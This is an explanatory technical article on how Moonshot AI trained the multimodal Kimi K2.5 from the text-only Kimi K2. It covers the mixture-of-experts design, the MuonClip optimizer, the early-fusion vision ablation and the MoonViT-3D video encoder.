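# How Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 from the text-only Kimi K2

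## Kimi K2, the text-only starting point (2025)

Kimi K2.5 is a large AI model that takes in text, images and video and writes text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in January 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it. Moonshot made K2.5 by taking Kimi K2, a text-only language model from July 2025, and training it further on a mix of images, video and text. K2 makes up nearly all of K2.5 by size.

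A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. K2 has a fixed vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model repeats one exercise over trillions of tokens. It reads the beginning of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22%.

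A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are in large matrices. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment. Engineers can resume training from a checkpoint or use it to start a different run.

A newly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training shifts it towards those that score higher. Moonshot released K2 both before post-training, as K2-Base, and after it, as K2-Instruct. Moonshot made K2.5 by continued pretraining, which resumes next-token prediction from an already pretrained checkpoint with a new mix of data. The checkpoint came from near the end of K2's pretraining, so K2.5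 does not build on K2-Instruct's weights.

### One token's path through the network

K2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each token enters as a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, and passes through 61 layers. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The first layer has one ordinary feed-forward network. Each of the other 60 instead has a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of 384 small parallel networks of which each token uses only a few.

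The technical report *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's design as a modification of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers (ordinary, without experts) | 61 (3) | 61 (1) |
| Experts per MoE layer | 256 | 384 |
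| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Suppose the token is "bank" in a sentence about a river. By the time its vector $u$ reaches the experts, attention has already mixed in something of "river". A router holds one vector $e_i$ for each expert and computes a score between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into that range:

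$$s_i = \sigma(u \cdot e_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 384.$$

The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other 376 do no work on it. Each chosen expert $E_i$ maps the 7,168 numbers to 2,048 and back again. The layer adds up the eight results in proportion to their scores, together with the output of the shared expert, which processes every token, and the original vector. With $T$ for the set of eight, and leaving out normalisation and constant factors, the result is

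$$h = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(u), \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}.$$

This routing comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which also addresses a common failure in which the router comes to send most tokens to a few experts and the rest learn little. DeepSeek's method adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router picks the eight. Training raises the bias for experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many, while the weights $g_i$ still depend only on the raw scores. Lockwood's reference notes, *Kimi K2.5*, list the same routing method for K2.5. The same router and experts can also process a vector that represents a piece of an image, because the arithmetic doesn't require $u$ to come from a word.

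Bai and colleagues define sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number active, so K2's is 384 / 8 = 48. Each token uses 32.6 billion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters, or about 3%. This is more than one forty-eighth (about 2%) because attention, the shared expert and the first layer work on every token. A rough count from the published dimensions puts almost all the parameters in the experts. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters, which comes to 1.01 trillion over 384 experts and 60 layers. Each token uses nine experts per layer, counting the shared one, for about 24 billion parameters, and attention and the remaining parts account for the other 9 billion or so.

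Moonshot chose a sparsity of 48 after a series of small training runs. Bai and colleagues held the number of active parameters fixed, varied the number of experts, and found that more experts always lowered the loss. The gains shrank as sparsity rose. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with sparsity 48 needed 1.69 times less computation than one with sparsity 8, but only 1.15 times less than one with sparsity 32, the sparsity of DeepSeek-V3. Adding experts also doesn't save memory, because every expert has to stay in memory whether or not a given token uses it. During training, the parameters and their gradients took up about 6 terabytes across 256 processors.

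Moonshot reduced the number of attention heads, however, to save computation on long inputs. In attention, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, then takes a weighted average of their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query better. Each head does this separately, and K2 runs 64 heads in parallel in each layer. In Moonshot's tests, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but at an input length of 128,000 tokens, using 128 heads instead of 64 would have increased the computation for running the model by 83%.

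A model that writes long answers must also store the keys and values for every previous token. K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), again from DeepSeek, which stores one compressed vector per token and recovers the information for all the heads from it. In the configuration that Lockwood lists, the compressed vector has 512 numbers per layer, while the uncompressed keys alone would take 12,288 (64 heads of 192 numbers each). This compression rules out the simplest way to keep attention stable during training.

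### MuonClip and the problem of exploding logits

An optimizer is the rule that turns the error on a batch of text into a change of the parameters. For each parameter, the training program computes a gradient, which tells how the loss would respond to a small change. AdamW, for years the usual optimizer, sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer method, treats a whole weight matrix as one object. It keeps a running sum $M$ of recent gradients and decomposes it as $M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ records how strongly $M$ acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Usually a few directions dominate. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and takes its step along $UV^{\top}$, which has equal strength in all of them, so the matrix also learns along directions where the gradient is weak. (In practice a short iterative calculation approximates $UV^{\top}$, since an exact decomposition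 at every step would be slow.)

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Moonshot, adapted Muon to larger models with two additions. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, which counters their tendency to grow. A scaling factor keeps Muon's steps about as large as AdamW's, whatever the shape of the weight matrix. In the paper's experiments, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation. Moonshot had a particular interest in such an optimizer because good text is in limited supply, and Muon lets a model learn more from each token.

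At larger scale, a new problem appeared in attention. Attention scores the match between a query and a key with a number called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into weights that sum to one. Softmax is exponential, so a token with a logit 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, plain Muon quickly drove the largest logits past 1,000. Bai and colleagues write that logits of that size usually lead to sudden jumps in the loss and occasionally to a run that never recovers.

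They rejected two existing remedies. Capping the logits after the multiplication leaves the underlying products free to keep growing. Normalising each query and key before the multiplication (QK-Norm) needs the full keys, and MLA exists precisely to avoid building those when the model runs. Their own remedy, QK-Clip, acts on the weights. For each head $h$, the training program records the largest logit in the current batch $B$,

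$$S^h_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \max_{X \in B}\, \max_{i,j}\, Q^h_i \cdot K^h_j ,$$

where $X$ is one training sample, $Q^h_i$ and $K^h_j$ are the query and key of tokens $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is their length. Once Muon has taken its step, the program compares this number with a threshold $\tau$ and rescales the matrices that produce queries and keys:

$$\gamma_h = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}\right), \qquad W^h_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\; W^h_q, \qquad W^h_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma_h}\; W^h_k .$$

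Moonshot set $\tau$ to 100. If a head's largest logit reaches 400, then $\gamma_h$ is 0.25, both matrices shrink by half, and the same query and key would now give a logit of 100. A head below the threshold has $\gamma_h = 1$ and is unchanged. In MLA, all the heads share the part of the key that encodes a token's position, so shrinking it for one head would affect the others. For that part, QK-Clip leaves the key alone and multiplies the query by the full $\gamma_h$, which has the same effect on the logit. MuonClip combines Muon, weight decay, step scaling and QK-Clip.

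Bai and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why Muon is more prone to this than AdamW. The size of a logit cannot exceed the product of the sizes of the two token vectors and the two matrices. Normalisation limits the size of the token vectors, so the growth must come from the matrices. Muon's steps are equally large in every direction, so they are more likely than AdamW's to line up with directions in which a matrix is already strong, and the logit multiplies two such matrices together.

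K2's training run fits the view of QK-Clip as a temporary aid. The largest logits rose to the cap of 100 early on, stayed there, and declined after about 30% of training. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads (roughly 500 out of 3,904) triggered the clip at least once, and none did afterwards. At 67 million tokens per step, the whole run took about 231,000 steps, so QK-Clip was inactive for most of the run before Moonshot saved the checkpoint that K2.5 starts from. The published loss curve shows no spikes, though it omits the very beginning. The evidence that the clip does no harm comes from two much smaller models, with 3 billion parameters each, where a stricter threshold of 30 left the loss and the test scores essentially unchanged. A trillion-parameter run without QK-Clip would have directly tested whether K2 needed it, but it would have been expensive.

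Other developers have since adopted parts of the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models pretrained with Muon, and *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another MoE model, adopts QK-Clip itself. *Musec* (2026) tracked weight growth in a small language model and found that MuonClip partly restrained the query and key matrices but left the others large, as expected, since QK-Clip acts only on the query and key weights. K2 evidently still trained smoothly. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) makes query-key normalisation work with latent attention, contrary to a premise of the K2 report. In a test with 400 million parameters, this normalisation kept the logits lower than QK-Clip did, with fewer large gradient spikes. QK-Clip therefore seems to be a workable solution but perhaps not the best one, although nobody has published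 that comparison at anything near K2's size.

### How many tokens K2 read

Bai and colleagues report that K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, while *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on the later model, gives 15 trillion. The detailed training schedule supports the higher figure. K2 was trained on 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate (which sets how large a step the optimizer takes), then on 5.5 trillion while the rate fell to a tenth of that. A closing phase added 400 billion tokens in sequences of about 4,000 and 60 billion in sequences of about 32,000, to prepare the model for long inputs. Bai and colleagues do not make clear whether the 15.5 trillion includes these 460 billion. The closing phase begins at exactly the learning rate where the main schedule ends, which suggests that the 460 billion are additional, for a total just under 16 trillion.

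So the "15 trillion" in the K2.5 report is a rounded figure, and the difference is too small to affect anything that follows. Confusing it with the token count for K2.5's joint training on images and text would matter more, because that training used about 15 trillion additional tokens. The language model inside K2.5 was therefore trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, about half of them before training included images.

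Some of K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens came from text rewritten by a language model. Moonshot had the model rewrite some of its best material in different styles, so that K2 could train on the same facts several times without memorising one wording. In a test on an early K2 checkpoint, the model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewritings. For the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice. It also rewrote mathematical documents as study notes and translated others into English.

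### K2 Thinking

Post-training strongly emphasized making K2-Instruct an agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Simulated users set tasks for agents equipped with these tools, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that a language-model judge passed. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, where K2 graded its own responses against written criteria. The resulting model answered without reasoning at length first.

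Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). It has the same network dimensions as K2, but it writes out its reasoning step by step and calls tools as it reasons, making 200 to 300 calls in a row according to Moonshot's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. Moonshot also trained it to tolerate having its experts' weights rounded to four bits each, which roughly doubled its writing speed.

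Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, compares the model's scores with those of K2 0905, the September update of K2. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score without tools rose from 51.0 to 94.5. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, it rose from 7.4 to 60.2. The gains were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (81.9 to 84.6), and on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs (69.2 to 71.3). Long reasoning helped most on problems that take many steps. K2 Thinking is therefore a better baseline than the original K2 for measuring how the later training on images affected K2.5's performance on text, because much of the apparent gain over the original K2 would come from long reasoning, which Moonshot had already added before K2.5. On the AIME, K2.5 scores 96.1, which is 1.6 points above K2 Thinking.

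Neither Kimi K2 nor K2 Thinking could take images. In its launch post for the first version, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI told users that the model did not yet support vision and that the company planned to add thinking and visual understanding. K2 Thinking added thinking but not visual understanding.

### The three parts of K2.5

K2.5 added vision by placing two new components in front of the language model, K2. The vision encoder, MoonViT-3D, turns images and short groups of video frames into vectors. Those vectors have the wrong length for K2, so a projector, a small feed-forward network, converts each one into the 7,168 numbers that K2's layers take as input. K2 then receives the converted vectors in the same sequence as the vectors for words. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts the model, lists the encoder at 400 million parameters, about 1/2,600 of the language model's total. It also lists the same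 61 layers, 384 experts and 64 attention heads that K2 had in July 2025.

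## Moonshot's experiment on when to add images

A developer with a fixed amount of text and image data can mix the two from the start of training (early fusion), or train on text alone for a long time and add the images near the end (late fusion). Moonshot compared these approaches in a set of training runs and cites the result as its reason for how it trained K2.5.

The vision ratio, which is the share of visual tokens in the training mix once images are added, also changes in the comparison. When images are added later, less of the run remains, so including the same number of visual tokens requires a higher ratio.

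### How developers added vision in 2025

In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot presents late fusion as conventional wisdom. It says developers add visual tokens mainly late in training, at ratios of 50% or more, because they expect the model to acquire visual abilities faster that way. For this, Moonshot cites the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, and the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from ByteDance.

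| | Qwen3-VL | Seed1.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Language model at the start | Qwen3 text models | ByteDance's own text model, trained on trillions of tokens |
| Training of the projector only | 67 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |
| Training of the whole model | about 1 trillion, then about 1 trillion with longer inputs | 3 trillion |
| Final stage, with the longest inputs | 100 billion | 240 billion |
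| Text-only share of the data | not given | about 5% in the 3-trillion stage |

Both teams added images late, starting from an existing text model. They first trained only the projector, keeping the parameters of the encoder and the language model fixed. This let the projector learn to produce usable vectors before images could affect the language model's weights. ByteDance found that skipping this step led to a slightly higher loss and worse performance.

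The two reports give less support for the high ratio. The Qwen team mixed text-only data into every stage that trained the whole model and increased the share of text-only data in the second trillion-token stage, but its training recipe doesn't include a vision ratio. ByteDance found that about 5% text-only data was enough to maintain the model's language ability. The other 95% was mainly captioned images, documents with pictures, and exercises in locating objects and reading text in images. These also contain text, so visual tokens made up less than 95% of the mix, but ByteDance doesn't say how much less.

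ByteDance said it chose late fusion because it made it easier to run experiments and revise the model quickly. It didn't choose it in the expectation of faster learning. A team that changes its visual data can go back to the same text model instead of repeating the text training. The Qwen team comes closer to an argument about learning. It describes a "divide-and-conquer" approach to science and mathematics, in which it developed visual perception and reasoning in language separately before combining them, but it doesn't compare this with mixing the two from the start.

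Late fusion was nevertheless the norm among models with published recipes. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (Keh, Mercat et al., 2025) lists nine earlier vision-language models or model families, all of which started from a fully pretrained language model. Their ratios of text to image data varied much more. Five used no text-only data when they trained on images, while DeepSeek-VL kept 70% text. Moonshot's description of common practice is therefore more accurate about the timing than about the ratio.

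### Three schedules with the same data

Moonshot's experiment is an ablation, a set of training runs that differ in one design choice so that developers can see its effect. Moonshot fixed the total number of text tokens and the total number of visual tokens, then trained with vision ratios of 10%, 20% and 50%. To make the totals match, it calculated how long each model had to train on text alone before the images entered. If $s$ is the fraction of training that has passed when images enter and $r$ is the vision ratio from then on, visual tokens make up $(1-s)\,r$ of the whole run:

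$$1.0 \times 10\% = 0.5 \times 20\% = 0.2 \times 50\% = 10\%.$$

In a run of one trillion tokens, for example, every model would read 900 billion text tokens and 100 billion visual ones. Under the early schedule, one token in ten would be visual throughout. Under the late schedule, the model would read 800 billion text tokens first, and then 100 billion of each kind mixed together. (Moonshot doesn't give the actual length.)

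| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training completed when images enter | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Vision ratio from then on | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Visual tokens, share of whole run | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Text read after images enter, share of whole run | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Vision knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Vision reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images (OCR) | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
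| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

The early schedule scores highest on five of the six measures. It leads the late schedule by 4.8 points on vision reasoning, 4.2 on OCR, 2.4 on text knowledge and 1.6 on vision knowledge. On code, it leads both the middle and late schedules by 0.8 points. Text reasoning barely differs between schedules, with the middle one highest by 0.1 points.

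Moonshot draws two conclusions from these numbers that are hard to reconcile. It writes that the vision ratio had "minimal impact on final multimodal performance", then that early fusion with a lower ratio gives better results. A lead of 4.8 points over a score of 39.0 is an improvement of about 12%, which hardly seems minimal. A more cautious conclusion is that concentrating the images at the end did not help. The late schedule did not lead on any of the six measures, including the three visual ones, even though its model had trained on images most intensively just before the end. This is evidence against the expectation Moonshot set out to test, regardless of the size of the early schedule's advantage.

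### The dip in text scores

Moonshot also plotted the scores during training. Under the middle and late schedules, text scores fell when Moonshot first added images and then gradually recovered, a pattern it calls "dip-and-recover". Under the early schedule, text scores were more stable throughout.

Moonshot attributes the dip to a sudden change in the kind of input. Until images are added, the model trains only on vectors that represent text, and its weights adapt to them. Image vectors then make up a fifth or a half of the input. The weight changes that accommodate them also disrupt the model's handling of language, so text scores fall until further training restores them. A model trained on both kinds of input from the start doesn't face this sudden change.

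This explanation is plausible and the dip supports it, but other causes could produce a similar curve. One is an untrained projector. If it starts from random values, it outputs vectors that are close to noise, and the language model's weights change in response. The Qwen team and ByteDance both trained the projector first. Moonshot did the same for K2.5 but doesn't report whether it did so in the experiment. Moonshot also credits early fusion with "smoother gradient landscapes" and with avoiding a "representation collapse". It reports no measurements of gradients or of the model's internal representations, so these are conjectures about why the scores differ.

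The dip may account for part of the gap in the final text scores. After the images enter, the middle schedule has text equal to 40% of the whole run in which to recover, while the late schedule has only 10%. The text-knowledge scores also fall from 45.5 for the early schedule to 43.9 for the middle and 43.1 for the late. If the late model had too little training left to recover, its disadvantage in text would shrink in a longer run. Moonshot's plots can't settle this because their axes, labelled "Steps" and "Score", have no numbers to show how deep the dip was or how many tokens the recovery took.

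### Timing, ratio and noise

The experiment is hard to interpret mainly because timing and ratio change together. The early schedule has the lowest ratio and the late schedule has the highest, so the scores would look the same whether only the 50% ratio was harmful or only the late start was. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) state in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that with fixed amounts of text and visual data, the starting time determines the ratio. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, instead held the ratio constant and moved only the start, but in a run of fixed length a later start then also means less visual data.

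The dependence holds only if images stay in the mix until the end. A fourth run, which Moonshot does not report, could have used a 50% ratio during the first fifth of training and text alone afterwards. It would have had the same data and ratio as the late schedule, with the timing reversed. The model might have lost some of what it had learned from images during the long text phase, but the result would still have helped to separate the two explanations.

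Keh and colleagues had already varied timing and ratio separately, but without holding the total amount of training constant. They took checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way through its training on 4.3 trillion text tokens, and added an untrained model for comparison. They trained each one on a further 28 billion tokens, 10% of them from captioned images, and then fine-tuned it on visual tasks. Visual and text scores both rose with the amount of earlier text training up to the 80% checkpoint and fell at 100%. Adding images at 80% beat adding them to the finished model by an average of 2% across six tasks. They then varied the ratio using the 80% checkpoint. Using 10% to 20% visual data gave the best balance between visual and text performance, and leaving out text-only data hurt both.

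These results support Moonshot's preference for a low ratio. They seem to count against its preference for early images, but the two experiments differ too much to contradict each other directly. The model that Keh and colleagues started from scratch was trained on 28 billion tokens in total, while the one from the 80% checkpoint was trained on more than 100 times as many. The models that received images early probably scored poorly because they had been trained on so little text. The main strength of Moonshot's design is that its fixed budget removes this problem.

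Their experiment also shows how the learning rate can distort this kind of comparison. The checkpoints from 20% to 80% continued on the original schedule, but by the end of text training the rate was too low for the finished model to learn much from new data. Keh and colleagues therefore raised it again, and they caution that this could have affected the result at 100%. Moonshot doesn't describe the learning rate in its own ablation. If the schedule was shaped like K2's, constant at first and falling later, the late model saw all its images while the rate was falling, whereas the early model saw about two thirds of its images at the full rate. Larger training steps could then explain some of the early model's lead in vision.

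Moonshot also doesn't report the size of the models or the number of tokens they were trained on, both of which could affect the result. Keh and colleagues found that a model with 79 million parameters did better with larger shares of visual data than their 1.4-billion-parameter model did, so the best ratio for the smaller models in Moonshot's experiment may not be the best at K2's size.

Some of the gaps between the scores may also be due to chance. Moonshot gives no error bars and doesn't name the tests behind the six scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and two models each answer about 40% of them correctly. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between the scores a standard error of about 2.2 points. The error of the difference is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions. On such a test, a gap of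 4.8 points would probably be real, but a gap of 0.8 could easily be chance. With many more questions, even the small gaps might be reliable.

Training adds a second source of chance, because two runs with the same recipe but different random starting values end with slightly different scores. The schedules rank in the same order on four of the six measures, which makes pure luck less likely. But Moonshot shows one curve per schedule on each measure, so a schedule's six scores apparently come from a single model, and one lucky run could raise several of them together. Repeating each schedule two or three times would have shown how much the scores vary from run to run.

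There is therefore reasonably good evidence that adding images early at a low ratio did no harm in Moonshot's setting, and moderate evidence that this combination improved visual reasoning and OCR. There is only weak evidence about whether the timing or the ratio was responsible.

Even a clear win for early fusion would not have settled the choice most developers faced in 2025. Moonshot's experiment used a fixed budget that included the text training, so starting with images required no extra training. A developer who already had a good text model would have to repeat that training to use early fusion. Moonshot was in that position with K2, and it too added images to an existing text model.

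## Training the vision encoder

Before adding images to K2's training, Moonshot trained an encoder, MoonViT-3D, to turn pixels into useful vectors. It did this in a separate stage, mostly using a much smaller language model in place of K2. MoonViT-3D extends MoonViT, which Moonshot had built for Kimi-VL, a small vision-language model from April 2025.

### From pixels to vectors

MoonViT is a vision transformer, a transformer that works on pieces of an image instead of words. It cuts the image into square patches, 14 pixels on a side. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A learned matrix $W$ maps this list, $x_p$, to a vector of 1,152 numbers, and the encoder adds another vector for the patch's position:

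$$z_p = W x_p + b + e_{\text{pos}(p)}.$$

So far, the vector describes only the colours and position of one small square patch. The encoder's 27 layers of attention and feed-forward networks then combine information from different patches. Every patch can draw on every other patch of the same image, so the vector for a piece of black rubber can come to represent part of a bicycle wheel. In K2, by contrast, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The encoder's dimensions, given in the configuration file of a Kimi-VL model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, imply about 15 million parameters per layer, or roughly 410 million in all.

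An image of 448 by 448 pixels has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. To avoid using that many tokens for one picture, the model groups the patches into two-by-two blocks after the last layer and joins the four vectors of each block end to end, which makes 4,608 numbers. The two-layer projector then converts these to the length that K2 needs. Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and the image takes up 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. A copy of K2.5's configuration file, also on Hugging Face, confirms the patch size of 14 and the two-by-two merging.

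### SigLIP as the starting point

Moonshot did not start the encoder from random weights. It used those of SigLIP-SO-400M, an image encoder from Google with about 400 million parameters. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced the training method, which is a form of contrastive learning. An image encoder produces one vector for each image, a text encoder produces one for each caption, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar and those of other pairs dissimilar. For image $i$ with vector $x_i$ and caption $j$ with vector $y_j$, the loss is

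$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \sigma\big(m_{ij}\,(t\, x_i \cdot y_j + b)\big),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the caption belongs to the image and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. A batch of 32,000 images with their captions gives about a billion combinations, of which only 32,000 are correct. Earlier contrastive methods used a softmax, which needs an image's scores for all the captions in the batch before it can give the loss for any of them. The sigmoid treats each combination as a separate yes-or-no question, which makes very large batches easier to handle. Zhai and colleagues tried batches of up to a million but found that about 32,000 was enough.

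This training teaches an encoder to recognise the kinds of things that captions mention. It does less to teach the encoder to preserve small details, because the loss depends on a single vector for the whole image. An encoder can match a chart to the caption "a chart of rainfall in Spain" without distinguishing the numbers on the axis. A language model needs those numbers to answer questions about the chart, so Moonshot trained the encoder further.

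### Images of different sizes

SigLIP's position vectors form a table for images of one fixed size. To handle images of other sizes, the *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses patch packing, a method from *Patch n' Pack* (2023), which introduced a vision transformer called NaViT. Squeezing a long receipt into a square would distort its text, and cutting large images into tiles of a standard size, a common alternative, adds complicated steps for splitting and reassembling.

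Patch packing keeps each image's shape and puts the patches from several images in a single sequence. For example, a 448 by 448 pixel photo contributes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and a 280 by 1,120 pixel receipt contributes 20 × 80 = 1,600, for a sequence of 2,624. The software records where each image ends and restricts attention to patches from the same image. Packing avoids spending computation on padding images to a common size, and *Patch n' Pack* found that it made training significantly more efficient.

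MoonViT needs a position for every patch, whatever the shape of the image. It interpolates SigLIP's table of position embeddings to fit the image, which preserves much of what SigLIP had learned, but the Kimi-VL team found this increasingly inadequate at higher resolutions. The team therefore added a two-dimensional rotary embedding, which rotates each patch's query and key in every attention layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. The match between two patches then depends on the vertical and horizontal distances between them, so the same rule works for a small icon and a full-page scan.

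The preprocessing code in a copy of K2.5 on Hugging Face shrinks images that exceed a set number of patches. It then pads the edges of each image so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. If a photo of 1,000 by 600 pixels is within the limit, it is padded to 1,008 by 616 and takes up 36 × 22 = 792 tokens.

### Four frames at a time

MoonViT-3D extends packing to video by cutting up to four consecutive frames into patches and flattening all the patches into one sequence. Attention runs over the whole sequence, so each patch can attend to any other patch in any of the frames. Images and video share the same layers and weights.

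In the code for running K2.5 in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the encoder adds little for video. It marks each frame's place in its group by giving the frame's patches one of four fixed time vectors. These vectors come from a formula, so video requires no additional trained parameters. The rotary embedding is the same for every frame, and a single image gets no time vector.

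After the last layer, the encoder averages the vectors from the same location in all the frames. For a group of $T$ frames, the result at row $r$ and column $c$ is

$$\bar z_{r,c} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,r,c}, \qquad T \le 4.$$

The two-by-two merging and the projector then work on these averages, so four frames take up as many tokens as one image of the same size. This reduces computation only in the language model. The encoder still processes every patch of every frame, and joint attention increases its computation. For frames 448 pixels on each side, attending to four frames separately would require about 4.2 million comparisons between patches per attention head and layer, while attending to them as one sequence of 4,096 patches requires 16.8 million.

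Averaging discards the order of the frames, so if the encoder had processed them separately, a ball rolling left and the same ball rolling right could have produced identical tokens. The time vectors and the attention between frames let the encoder record the direction of movement in each patch's vector before the averaging. *Kimi K2.5* credits this attention with a better understanding of fast motion and visual effects, but does not report a test without it or compare averaging with other ways of shortening video.

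### The token count for a long video

For its tests on long videos, Moonshot gave K2.5 2,048 frames, spaced evenly through each video, at a resolution of 448. If the frames are square, each has 256 tokens before the averaging over time, and the whole video has

$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 256}{4} = 131{,}072 \text{ tokens}.$$

This is half of K2.5's input window of 262,144 tokens (usually written as 256k). The other half leaves room for the question and the answer, which Moonshot limited to 64,000 tokens in these tests. Without the averaging, the frames alone would have taken 524,288 tokens, twice the window. Widescreen video would need fewer tokens if 448 pixels is the length of the longer side. A frame of 448 by 252 pixels would then have 16 × 9 = 144 tokens, and the total after averaging would be 73,728.

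For short videos, Moonshot used 128 frames at a resolution of up to 896. A square frame of that size has 1,024 tokens, so a short video takes at most 32,768 tokens after averaging. That is a quarter of the tokens for a long video, even though the short video's frames are sharper.

The averaging probably loses more detail in long videos, because the sampled frames are farther apart. In a two-hour film, 2,048 evenly spaced frames are about 3.5 seconds apart, so a group of four covers more than ten seconds and can easily include a cut between scenes. The encoder then averages patches that show unrelated things. K2.5 still scored well on long-video tests with this setting, so the lost detail may not matter much for the questions in those tests.

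### Training on captions alone

Moonshot trained MoonViT-3D on images and videos paired with text. The text included alt text (the short descriptions attached to images on web pages), machine-written captions, the coordinates of boxes around objects, and transcriptions of text in the images. The training had two steps, and the first accounted for nearly all of it.

In that first step, Moonshot connected the encoder to Moonlight-16B-A3B, its own MoE language model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Moonlight receives the visual vectors $V$ and predicts the accompanying text, $w_1, \dots, w_N$, one token at a time. The loss is the same as in K2's pretraining, except that each prediction also depends on $V$:

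$$L_{\text{caption}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, V).$$

Suppose the image shows a street sign and the text is the name on it. If the encoder's vectors don't distinguish the letters, Moonlight gives the correct name a low probability. The training program traces this error back through Moonlight's layers to the encoder and adjusts the encoder's weights. *Kimi K2.5* lists only the vision encoder as trained at this stage, so Moonlight's weights apparently stayed fixed. In that case, the loss could fall only if the encoder produced better visual vectors. This stage used about one trillion tokens.

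The second step connected the encoder to K2 and trained only the projector. K2 needed its own projector because Moonlight takes vectors of 2,048 numbers and K2 takes vectors of 7,168. Based on the dimensions given above, the new projector has about 54 million parameters. Moonshot calls this step "very short" but doesn't give a token count, and says it made the start of joint training smoother.

Kimi-VL's encoder had a different training recipe.

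| | Kimi-VL (2025) | K2.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | SigLIP-SO-400M | SigLIP-SO-400M |
| Loss in the main step | contrastive loss plus twice the caption loss | caption loss only |
| Language model that predicts the captions | a tiny one | Moonlight |
| Tokens in the main step | 2 trillion | about 1 trillion |
| Video in the training data | no | yes |
| Second step | 100 billion tokens with Moonlight | very short, with K2 |
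| Parts trained in the second step | encoder and projector | projector only |

In Kimi-VL's main step, the encoder was trained on two losses at once. SigLIP's text encoder supplied the caption vectors for the contrastive loss, while the tiny language model predicted the text. The Kimi-VL team saw the tiny language model begin to read text in images as they added more transcription data. The second step adapted the encoder to Moonlight, Kimi-VL's language model. According to the *Kimi-VL Technical Report*, this greatly reduced Moonlight's initial error on visual input, which is some evidence that such a step is useful before joint training.

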